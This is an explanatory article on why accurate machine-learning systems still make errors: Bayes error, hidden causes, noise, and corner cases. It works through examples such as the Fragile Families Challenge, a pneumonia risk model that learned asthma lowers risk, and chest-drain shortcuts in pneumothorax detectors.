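# Corner cases, hidden causes and input noise: why real-world AI systems keep making some errors

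## What irreducible error is and how rare inputs, hidden causes and noise relate to it

Machine-learning systems use past examples to make predictions about new cases, such as whether an email is spam, whether a scan shows a tumour, or what marks a child will get at fifteen. Even accurate systems keep making some errors. Irreducible error is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictor for a given task and inputs. The inputs, also called features, are everything the system has received about a case when it must answer. Changing the inputs changes the task and the amount of irreducible error, and much of the disagreement in this field stems from that dependence.

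Errors that persist in otherwise accurate systems often have one of three sources. Some inputs are corner cases (or edge cases), which are rare or unusual inputs that matter for the task and that the system is likely to get wrong, such as a lorry lying on its side across a motorway. Some outcomes depend on a latent or hidden cause, a factor that affects the correct answer but is absent from the input, as when a borrower defaults because of an illness not recorded on the application form. Other inputs contain noise, random corruption introduced before the input reaches the model, for example in a camera sensor at night. A list of failures alone does not show which source caused each one. The sources differ in what it would take to remove the error, and explaining why requires a definition of the lowest error that any system could reach.

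### Identical inputs, different answers

Suppose a bank predicts loan defaults from application forms, and two applicants submit identical forms. One repays the loan and the other defaults. A model that reads only the form must treat them alike, so whether it predicts repayment or default, it will be wrong about one of them. Guessing at random for each applicant also gets one of the two wrong on average. This is true of any kind of model, however large it is and however long it is trained.

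One can count these unavoidable mistakes in a finite data set. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), a paper on classifiers made of if-then rules, does so by grouping records with identical features. A rule list gives every record in a group the same label, so the fewest mistakes it can make in that group is the number of records with the less common label. The sum of these numbers over all groups is a lower bound on the mistakes of any rule list, and one can compute it before training.

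That count applies to only one data set. A limit that also covers future cases requires a probability distribution, here a description of how often each combination of input and correct label occurs in the population where the system will work. X is the input, Y is the correct label, and P(Y = y | X = x) is the share of cases with input x whose label is y. A classifier is a rule that assigns one label to each possible input.

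The best such rule is easy to state: for each input, choose the label with the largest share. This rule is the Bayes classifier. No other classifier has a lower error rate, because the error at any input is one minus the share of the chosen label, and picking the largest share makes that error as small as it can be at every input separately. The error rate of the Bayes classifier is the Bayes error, for which lecture slides from the University of Arizona give the formula

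Bayes error = E[ 1 − max<sub>y</sub> P(Y = y | X) ]

where E stands for the average over inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. So one takes the probability of the likeliest label at each input, subtracts it from 1, and averages the results. With only two labels, what remains after the subtraction is the probability of the less likely label, and this is the form that Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, use. The Bayes error is zero when the classes separate completely, so that no input can carry more than one label. It depends only on the distribution of the data, as *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) notes, and nothing about any particular model enters into it.

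The Bayes classifier is an idealisation because nobody has the true probabilities for a real task. Even someone who had them would make errors. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that an input can have a chance strictly between 0 and 1 of belonging to a given class even when every relevant probability is known exactly. An ordinary classifier returns the same answer for that input every time, while the true class varies from case to case.

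### A worked example

Suppose a population's inputs come in only two patterns. Pattern A makes up 80% of cases, of which 95% are labelled "yes". Pattern B makes up the other 20%, of which 60% are labelled "no" and 40% "yes".

| Pattern | Share of all cases | Best answer | Error with that answer | Contribution to the Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | 5% | 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% |
| B | 20% | no | 40% | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% |
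| Both | 100% | | | 12% |

The Bayes error is 12%, and two thirds of it comes from a fifth of the cases. A billion more examples would make the estimates of 95% and 60% more precise but would not reduce the Bayes error. Randomly answering "no" 60% of the time in pattern B, to match the split there, would not help either. The classifier would then be wrong on 48% of B, compared with 40% if it always answered "no".

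Now suppose we can measure another factor, and that within pattern B every case with the factor is a "yes" and every case without it is a "no". Pattern B then contributes nothing to the Bayes error, which falls to 4%. The lowest possible error fell because the inputs changed, not because the algorithm improved.

Trained models usually make more than the irreducible error because they differ from the best possible predictor. This additional error is called learning error. For example, a crude model that answers "yes" to every case in the original population is wrong on 5% of A and 60% of B, which comes to 4% + 12% = 16% of all cases. Of those 16 percentage points, 12 are irreducible with these inputs and 4 are learning error, which the model would eliminate if it learned to answer "no" on pattern B.

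### The same split for numerical predictions

Many systems predict a number, such as a price or a school grade, and their developers often score them by squared error: the gap between prediction and outcome, multiplied by itself. For this score there is an exact identity:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, explain irreducible error using groups of people whose recorded features are identical. A model must predict the same number for everyone in a group, and the best such number is the group's true average outcome. Irreducible error is the variance within groups, which is the average squared distance between individuals' outcomes and their group's average. Learning error is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the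 true group averages.

A short calculation shows why the two parts add up to the whole error. Let r(X) be the true average outcome at input X and p(X) the model's prediction. The model's error, Y − p(X), then equals (Y − r(X)) − (p(X) − r(X)). Squaring this gives the squares of the two differences and a cross term, −2(Y − r(X))(p(X) − r(X)). Among cases with the same input, p(X) − r(X) is constant and Y − r(X) averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) gives this derivation for yes/no outcomes, where r(X) is the true probability of a "yes" and the irreducible part is the average of r(X) × (1 − r(X)).

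For patterns A and B, that average is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.086. It differs from the 12% above because it measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened, while the 12% is the share of answers that are wrong. The amount of irreducible error therefore depends on the score used as well as on the inputs.

The identity is useful mainly because it shows which decisions affect which part of the error. According to Lundberg and colleagues, the choice of outcome and the choice of features affect both parts, while the number of training cases and the learning method affect only learning error. Statisticians often divide learning error further into bias (how far the average prediction, taken over all the training sets one might have drawn, is from the true value) and variance (how much the predictions change from one training set to the next). *Sources of Uncertainty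 in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) also uses this finer division, and its irreducible term likewise does not include the trained model.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the research divides uncertainty, meaning doubt about a prediction before the outcome is known, into two kinds. People attribute aleatoric uncertainty to chance in the data and epistemic uncertainty to the model's lack of knowledge. The usual view is that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

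In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up only the meaning of the word. In machine learning, the missing knowledge is usually about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) describes this part of the uncertainty as what a larger training set would reduce.

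The two pairs of terms correspond closely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) divides a classifier's expected loss at a given input into the Bayes risk, which it calls aleatoric, and the excess above it, called epistemic. The survey adds that nobody can apply this division directly in practice because the true data distribution is unknown.

The label "aleatoric" is also less permanent than the coin example suggests, because it depends on what the input includes. Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome at a given input and count everything else as epistemic. On that definition, a fair die is purely aleatoric for someone who measures nothing, but if the input included every relevant physical quantity, the roll would be determinate and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman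 give the example of two classes that overlap when the data have one feature and separate when a second is added. They note that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down. The newly measured factor in pattern B would have the same effect, since it lowers the floor from 12% to 4%, but a model reaches the new floor only after it has learned how the factor relates to the outcome. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) is among the works that now reject reducibility as the test for telling the two kinds apart.

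### Where the three sources belong

Hidden causes raise the Bayes error. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, note that the inputs seldom determine the outcome completely, because hidden factors also play a part, and so even the best model makes some errors. Gruber and colleagues show how much a missing factor adds to the squared error. The variance of the outcome at a given input equals the average variance that would remain if the factor were part of the input, plus the average squared difference between the best predictions with and without the factor. In pattern B, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Anyone who knew the hidden factor could predict every outcome exactly, so no variance would remain, and the whole 0.24 comes from not measuring the factor.

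In classification, a missing factor raises the Bayes error only if knowing it would sometimes change the best answer. Suppose a factor divides pattern A into two equal halves, one with 90% "yes" and one with 100%. The best answer is "yes" in both halves, so A still contributes 4% to the Bayes error. Measuring the factor would make the stated probabilities more accurate but would not prevent any wrong answers.

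Noise in the input acts much like a hidden cause, because it makes different situations look the same. Suppose the sensor that tells A from B misreads 5% of each. Pattern A is four times as common as B, so misread A cases form a sizeable part of everything that looks like B, and the apparent B cases split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". The best possible classifier for these readings is wrong 15.8% of the time, up from 12% without the noise. Gruber and colleagues treat noise as a special kind of hidden variable. The clean scene is hidden, and the model receives only a corrupted picture of it. As the corruption grows, the feature carries less information about the outcome, until including it no longer helps.

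The crude model that answers "yes" to everything had clean readings and was wrong 16% of the time, while a perfect classifier with the faulty sensor is wrong 15.8% of the time. Their test results would be hard to tell apart, but more training could reduce the crude model's error to 12%, whereas only a better sensor or additional input could reduce the perfect classifier's error.

A corner case with one clear answer is a different matter. Say that a certain pattern turns up once in 10,000 cases and always has the same correct label. Its contribution to the Bayes error is 0.0001 × (1 − 1) = 0. The Bayes classifier gets it right every time, however rare it is. The difficulty lies in training. Each randomly drawn example has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being something else, so a training set of 10,000 examples misses the pattern entirely with probability

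(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. With 30,000 examples the chance falls to about 5%. An unseen pattern does not guarantee a failure, since a model may carry over the right answer from similar cases, and one example in 10,000 does not guarantee that the model learns it. But when the model does get the pattern wrong, the mistake is learning error in full. It is also nearly invisible in the average. A model that always fails on this pattern adds one hundredth of a percentage point to its error rate, which is still a hundred wrong answers in every million decisions.

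Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that all uncertainty is epistemic in an idealised setting where every input has exactly one correct label and the training data contain no noise. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) reaches the same result from a Bayesian starting point, where the aleatoric part is zero for any observed data if every labelling under consideration is deterministic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also describe an early fatal crash of a self-driving car after 130 million miles of testing. Other researchers had attributed the crash to extremely rare circumstances and cited it as a reason to take epistemic uncertainty seriously. That explanation is an interpretation of one accident, and it does not show that the car's sensors had captured everything needed to avoid it.

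Real failures often combine these sources. A pedestrian in a costume at night in heavy snow is rare, and the camera image may also be too poor to show what is there. Rarity then accounts for some of the error and noise for the rest, but only the noise adds to the irreducible error. The sources can also make each other worse. Blanzeisky and Cunningham simulated 5,000 college applicants, raised the irreducible error by adding random noise to their test scores, and trained seven kinds of classifier on the result. As the noise grew, the models increasingly under-predicted admissions for the disadvantaged group. They suggest this happens because high irreducible error favours simpler models, which tend to miss the weaker signals in the data. They list scarce examples of a group as a separate problem from irreducible error, but expect it to do more damage where that error is high.

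The error in patterns A and B is easy to divide into reducible and irreducible parts because the probabilities were given. A test on a real system gives only the total, say 16%. Researchers also disagree about whether "irreducible" means irreducible with the inputs at hand or with any inputs that anyone could ever collect, and about how much of the error seen in practice is irreducible. For Lundberg and colleagues, irreducible error is a property of the task as defined, so the 8 percentage points in pattern B were irreducible until the new measurement changed the task. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that such statements hold only relative to the information available at the time. They reserve the word for randomness that would remain after perfect measurement and perfect modelling. By their definition, those 8 points were reducible all along, although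 nobody could have known it.

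## The view that hidden causes limit every predictor

People who hold that hidden causes limit every predictor argue that, for many outcomes, the inputs available when a decision is due leave out so much of what matters that even the best possible predictor would do badly. The bank with two identical application forms, for example, has to decide about both of them today. It doesn't help the bank that a better-informed observer might have foreseen the illness that will make one applicant default. People can therefore hold this view without believing that lives or diseases are random.

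### What a hidden cause costs

A short derivation shows how much error a hidden cause adds. Call the outcome Y, the inputs X and the hidden cause H. E[Y | X] is the average outcome among cases with the same inputs, and E[Y | X, H] is the average among cases that share the hidden cause as well. For any single case,

Y − E[Y | X] = (Y − E[Y | X, H]) + (E[Y | X, H] − E[Y | X])

Now square both sides and average over all the cases with the same inputs. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, just like the cross term in the split between irreducible and learning error, and what remains is the law of total variance:

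Var(Y | X) = E[ Var(Y | X, H) | X ] + Var( E[Y | X, H] | X )

The left side is the irreducible squared error at input X. On the right, E[ Var(Y | X, H) | X ] is the part that would remain if someone measured H, and Var( E[Y | X, H] | X ) is the part that measuring H would remove.

This equation does not include the model, so the minimum error is the same for a sociologist and a neural network with unlimited computing power. Calculating new features from X does not lower that minimum, because they cannot contain information that X lacks.

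Suppose 100 children have identical records at age nine. Ninety have an uneventful adolescence and average 3.0 on a four-point grade scale, while ten lose a parent and average 2.0. Within each group, the grades have a variance of 0.25. The average for all 100 is 2.9, so the bereavements add 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 to the variance, for a total of 0.34. With only the records, no one can predict the grades with a mean squared error below 0.34. Knowing which children would lose a parent could bring it down to 0.25, about a quarter lower.

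The same arithmetic limits how much of the error a single hidden cause can explain. An event that happens to a share p of these children and shifts their average by d adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. If one child in 100 lost a parent, rather than ten in 100, the contribution would fall from 0.09 to about 0.01. A rare event can therefore severely disrupt one child's schooling but barely affect a model's average error. If hidden causes are to explain poor predictions across a whole population, they must include a common one or a great many rare ones.

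A hidden cause also limits prediction only to the extent that the inputs fail to reveal it. If the record at age nine showed that a parent was already gravely ill, the later loss would be partly foreseeable, and a good model would allow for that. If X completely determined H, measuring H would not reduce the minimum error at all. The minimum error for a real outcome therefore has to be estimated from data.

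### The Fragile Families Challenge

Testing whether hidden causes limit every predictor requires detailed input data and many independent attempts at the same prediction. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a contest that had both.

The contest drew on a study that has followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers collected data at the birth and when the child was one, three, five, nine and fifteen. They interviewed mothers and fathers, and later teachers, other carers and the children. They visited homes, gave the children vocabulary and reading tests, and took notes on the neighbourhood. Social scientists designed the study to research how lives unfold, and scholars have used it in more than 1,000 papers.

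For the Challenge, the organisers compiled 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. They left out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, so teams could not see some possible causes. The task was to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship, eviction, a carer losing a job, and a carer taking part in job training. The organisers already had these outcomes, but outside researchers had not yet seen them. Teams received the outcomes for half the families (2,121) as training cases. The organisers used another 530 families for a public leaderboard and held back the remaining 1,591 for the final scoring, as Lundberg and colleagues describe in the appendix to their 2023 preprint.

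In the spring and summer of 2017, 160 teams sent in valid predictions, many of them made with machine-learning methods that social scientists rarely use. The score was

R²<sub>Holdout</sub> = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the training average for everyone)

with both errors summed over the held-back families. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than giving every child the same number.

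The best of the 160 entries scored 0.19 for school grades, which means its squared error was 19% lower than that of a prediction that ignored all 12,942 variables. Its typical error, measured as the square root of the squared error, was only 10% lower. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, report that the best scores for the six outcomes ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, with material hardship the highest. If anything, these scores are slightly too high, because the organisers picked the winners using data from the same families that they used to report the scores.

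The best entries were only somewhat better than an ordinary regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. Many entries were worse than this benchmark. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and averaging entries did not substantially improve the predictions. Every team predicted certain families badly, and the size of an error depended far more on the family than on the technique.

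This looks like what we would expect if all 160 teams had faced the same limit. Salganik and colleagues conclude that the low accuracy cannot easily be attributed to any particular researcher or method, and that seems right. The shared limit could be irreducible error, but it could also be a large learning error, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 cases, and these may be too few to work out how thousands of variables relate to a child's grades. The four-variable model predicted almost as well as the best entries, which is consistent with both explanations, since the other variables may add little information or the sample may be too small for anyone to extract what they add.

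The agreement among teams is also weaker evidence than it looks. When a method finds little useful information in the data, its best prediction for every child is close to the average. Different methods therefore tend to give similar answers, and they all miss the children with unusually high or low grades, who were the hardest to predict. This would happen whether the data lacked the necessary information or the methods failed to extract it.

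The 1,000 papers still have value despite the low scores. Many social scientists study differences between group averages, such as the gap in life expectancy between two parts of a population. Researchers can estimate these averages well even when individuals within each group vary enormously, but that variation makes individual outcomes hard to predict.

### What the survey could not see

To find out why the predictions failed, some of the same researchers interviewed the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, report 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They chose families in three cities from the held-back part of the Challenge data, including many with children whose grades were far above or far below what the winning algorithm had predicted. They also included some children whose grades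 it had predicted about right, to avoid reading too much into the life stories of outliers. Interviewers worked in pairs, and the lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

The researchers drew three sources of irreducible error from these conversations: events that happen after the inputs have been collected, factors that existed at the time but that nobody measured, and factors measured too coarsely. The table gives four of their cases, under pseudonyms. Bella's two figures come from Salganik and Edin, and the other figures come from Lundberg and colleagues.

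| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the inputs lacked | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father's sudden death and her mother's depression | Event after age nine |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | A term of online school in the basement | Event after age nine |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and relatives who kept her life steady | Never measured |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | How bad things were with her mother | Measured coarsely |

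Charles attended an online school and did his lessons in the family dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the one term whose grades went into the study, he worked in the basement instead and often played video games there. His mother then stopped this, and he says he got As in every later year. No survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded that term. Bella's case is similar but more serious. Lundberg, interviewed for Nautilus' *Can the path of a child's life*, gives a parent's death as an example of something no computational method can predict any better.

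Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small. An elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address in a better school's area, and later rebuilt their basement so that Lola and her mother could move in. An aunt gave the mother steady work. The survey could have measured most of this, but it had no good record of Lola's network. It did ask about Hennessey's difficulty. At nine, she was asked how close she felt to her mother and picked the lowest of four answers, "not very close". She later told her interviewer about physical fights, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her answer was the same as that of a child whose mother was merely distant, so the data did not distinguish between them.

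The interviewers looked for questions that would have fixed the predictions, but judged that no small set of additional variables would have greatly improved accuracy. This fits the arithmetic above. If there are many causes and each is rare, a question about helpful neighbours would correct Lola's prediction but barely improve average accuracy.

The stories are limited evidence of what caused the errors. The researchers picked families with large errors and then looked for what had gone wrong, and a long interview about almost anyone's adolescence will turn up a possible explanation. Keeping the lead interviewer uninformed guards against one bias, but the young people knew how they had done at school. Other children lose a father and keep their grades up, and interviews with 40 families cannot show how often that happens. Lundberg and colleagues write only that the events *may* have caused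 the gaps. They also treat the winning algorithm as an approximation to the best possible predictor given what researchers knew at the time. If it was a poor approximation, some of the children's outcomes were surprising only because the algorithm had learned badly.

The three sources also differ in how firmly they limit prediction. A longer questionnaire could have captured Lola's relatives, and a finer scale could have captured Hennessey's mother. Yan and Rahal's reply centres on such improvements. They argue that researchers are already eliminating much of the error that a fixed split classes as "irreducible". This reply is weaker for events after age nine. Researchers could include Bella's bereavement only by collecting the inputs later, and a prediction made at fourteen is less useful to someone who wanted to help her at nine.

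The interviews cannot show how much of the error on school grades comes from hidden causes and how much from poor learning. Nobody knows the split, and Lundberg and colleagues do not claim to. They argue more generally that the two are hard to reduce together, because adding features can lower irreducible error but gives the model more to learn. Even if each of the 12,942 features had only two values, there would be 2<sup>12,942</sup> possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities. The data cover only a few thousand children, because following people for years is expensive. Even adding children and questions together could raise or lower the total error, depending on whether the new cases are enough to learn how the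 new features matter.

That squeeze is the best argument for expecting low accuracy well beyond this one study, though the researchers call the extension speculative. They name two kinds of task that may be exceptions. In the first, a simple summary of the past contains most of the information, for example when last year's value of an outcome predicts this year's well. In the second, very little time passes between the inputs and the outcome, perhaps a day. They also leave open how well company and government records would predict outcomes. Such records cover many more people, but their contents may be less useful for prediction than a survey made for the purpose.

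### The asthma patients who seemed safe

Besides causing wrong answers in some cases, a hidden cause can lead a model to answer the wrong question correctly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project, funded by an American health-care programme, that trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. One of the systems produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

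Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that asthmatics were less likely to die of it was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. This care was the hidden cause. It came after the information that the models used, but it depended closely on asthma, which was part of that information.

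An ordinary accuracy test could not have caught this. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care, so a model scored better on them with the asthma rule than without it. The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team abandoned the networks anyway. It could have removed the asthma rule from them, but it worried that nobody could read a network to see what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

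The models could learn how asthmatics fare under intensive care, but the hospital needed to know how they would fare at home, and the records held little or nothing on that. Ten times as many records would have had the same gap. Recording the treatment as an additional feature would have revealed the gap but not filled it, because that also requires data on asthmatics who received ordinary care. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising treatment to get such data is usually unethical. In his 2017 account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds the condition missing from the rule, that asthmatics are at lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

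The records alone could not show this, but anyone with medical training could see that the rule was dangerous, and with a readable model they could delete it or reverse its sign. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to a data set from the project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a newer kind of readable model that was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared on it. The model found the asthma pattern again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as being at lower than average risk, which nobody had noticed the first time. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it. The project never used the neural networks on patients, so the harm they might have done remains a well-founded guess.

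### The collapsed lungs with a tube in them

The second medical case often appears alongside the asthma one, but its lesson is nearly the opposite. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain into that space. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC of 0.87 matched published results.

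A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain, and found that the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Of the collapsed lungs in the test set, 80% had a drain, so the good overall score came mostly from patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did badly on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

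A drain is a consequence of the diagnosis and is plainly visible in the image, so it is not a hidden cause like Bella's father or the intensive care. The model had relied on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right. The resulting errors were avoidable if an X-ray without a drain shows enough for a diagnosis, and *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) suggests that it usually does. Its dataset excluded every image with a drain, and its two detectors, trained on images marked with the location of the collapse, had AUCs above 0.94.

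The comparison with 0.77 is loose, because the patients, X-ray equipment and label quality all differed. Some of the original gap may also have arisen because cases without a drain are harder to detect, if doctors more often leave a small, faint collapse undrained. Still, given the later result, it is hard to argue that the X-rays lacked the necessary information. Most of the failure looks like learning error, so it doesn't support the view that hidden causes limit every predictor.

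The shortcut has persisted in newer models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had learned from medical images paired with text. Five did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a ranking score that corrects for how rare the disease is. (The paper's abstract reports this for all six, but its results section makes an exception for one model, which hardly beat guessing on most diseases.) Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained small classifiers on the internal representations of one of the five and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without.

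These results are hard to compare partly because it is unclear which images contain a drain. For patients without a collapsed lung, both teams relied on drain labels generated by another model. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that were marked as having none. Five images are very few, but such errors could blur the measured gap in both studies. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a cleaner design that makes the drain uninformative at test time. In its training set, 75% of the positive cases have a drain, but its test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and disease, so a model gains nothing by relying on the drain.

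### When the hidden cause becomes more common

A hidden cause can raise a model's error rate after the model has passed its tests. Suppose an outcome is "yes" exactly when an unmeasured factor is present, and the inputs are unrelated to that factor. If 10% of the training cases have the factor, the best rule is to answer "no" every time, which is wrong in 10% of cases. If a hospital elsewhere adopts this rule and 60% of its patients have the factor, the error rate there is 60%, even though the inputs may look exactly the same.

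At the new site, the best rule without the factor is to answer "yes" every time, which is wrong in 40% of cases. The floor has therefore risen from 10% to 40%. The other 20 percentage points of the jump are learning error, which retraining on local outcomes would remove. Only measuring the factor would remove the remaining error, bringing it to zero at both sites.

Predicted probabilities also become less accurate. A model that gave every case a 10% chance of "yes" was perfectly calibrated where it was trained, with an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. At the new site, where 60% of cases are "yes", the irreducible error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the outdated prediction adds (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25, for a total of 0.49. This is hard to guard against because comparing the inputs at the two sites would show no difference. The hospital finds out only when it checks the model's answers against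 what happened to its patients.

*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) covers tests of the X-ray classifier CheXNet on collapsed lungs. CheXNet performed poorly when none of the positive cases had chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition, and notably better as the share with drains rose. A hospital that wanted help with undiagnosed patients would therefore have got much lower accuracy than the headline figure. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), failures in medical imaging still often concentrate in such subgroups, and developers' available records do not always identify them. A better-trained detector could have kept its accuracy across hospitals because the collapse itself appears in the image, but no amount of training at the first site would have helped with a factor that leaves no trace in the inputs.

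The pneumonia model could have failed without being moved to a second site. If a hospital had relied on its predictions and sent asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the intensive care that kept them alive, and the predictions for them would no longer have been true.

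## How noise in the input limits accuracy and robustness

Noise limits a predictor much as a hidden cause does, but it corrupts information that was available. For example, a camera may face a pedestrian, or a clerk may have the right figure, but random error alters what is recorded. Noise is also easier to study, because engineers can often calculate how much a sensor adds.

### Where the noise comes from

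Light arrives as particles called photons, and each pixel of a camera counts the photons that hit it during the exposure. The count varies at random even if the scene is still. If a pixel receives N photons on average, its count typically deviates from N by √N, so its relative noise is 1/√N. That is 1% for a pixel collecting 10,000 photons and 10% for one collecting 100. Brightening a dark picture afterwards amplifies the noise along with the scene. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

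Rain on a camera lens bends light and distorts part of the image. Glare pushes pixels to the highest value they can record, which erases any differences above that value, so a white lorry may look identical to the bright sky behind it. Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. An echo that bounces off a crash barrier on its way back arrives late and can look like a second vehicle further away.

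Text and tables pick up noise too. A speech recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen", or a nurse swaps two digits of a blood pressure. These errors are hard to spot because the corrupted record often looks perfectly normal. (Mistakes in the answers used for training or scoring are label noise, a separate problem.)

### Two signals and one noisy reading

Suppose the true signal is either +1 or −1, equally often, and a sensor adds Gaussian noise (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to answer "+1" for positive readings and "−1" for negative ones. It fails when the noise pushes a reading across zero, which takes a deviation of more than 1 in the wrong direction. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

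Bayes error = Φ(−1) ≈ 15.9%

The chance that a reading x came from +1 is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2x</sup>). This is 98% for a reading of 2 but only 65% for a reading of 0.3. About a third of the readings at 0.3 come from the other signal, and they are identical to the ones that come from +1.

A program that cleans up the reading before the classifier cannot help here, because it also receives only 0.3. Its output may look clean, but the program has filled in the missing part with what is usually true. Cleaning can still be worthwhile in a real system, because it can make the remaining information easier to learn from and so reduce learning error.

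Noise in one measurement also does little harm if other measurements carry the same information. People recognise a horse in a grainy photograph because thousands of pixels together show its outline. Accuracy may therefore change little as noise increases, then drop once the spare information runs out.

### Averaging, and faults that readings share

Taking more readings is the simplest way to recover a noisy signal. If four readings have independent noise, their average has half the standard deviation of a single reading, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of readings. The noise must then exceed two standard deviations, rather than one, to cause an error, so the Bayes error falls from 15.9% to Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%. The three extra readings are new inputs, so this is consistent with the claim that a model cannot restore lost information.

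Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel, but it does not remove an error common to all the readings. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from a disturbance that affects every reading equally, such as a smear on the lens. The average of n readings then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/n. With four readings the error is 10.3%, and with infinitely many it is still 7.9%. If the readings share all of their noise, averaging them does not reduce the error at all.

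Ten frames from a camera with a dirty lens are therefore much less useful than they look. A radar alongside the camera may help more, even if it is less precise, because dirt on the lens doesn't affect it. Heavy rain can degrade both at once, so even different sensors are not fully independent.

### Why demanding robustness raises the minimum error

Robustness here means giving the right answer to an input and the same answer to every other input within a small distance of it. Researchers became interested in robustness because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a model fail. An attacker looks for the most damaging change, which random noise seldom produces.

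In the two-signal example, this demand raises the minimum error from 15.9% to 30.9%. If an attacker can shift any reading by up to 0.5, the best attack is to move every +1 reading down by 0.5 and every −1 reading up by 0.5. The readings then centre on +0.5 and −0.5 with the same noise as before, so no classifier can have an error below Φ(−0.5) ≈ 30.9%. A cut-off at zero achieves this minimum.

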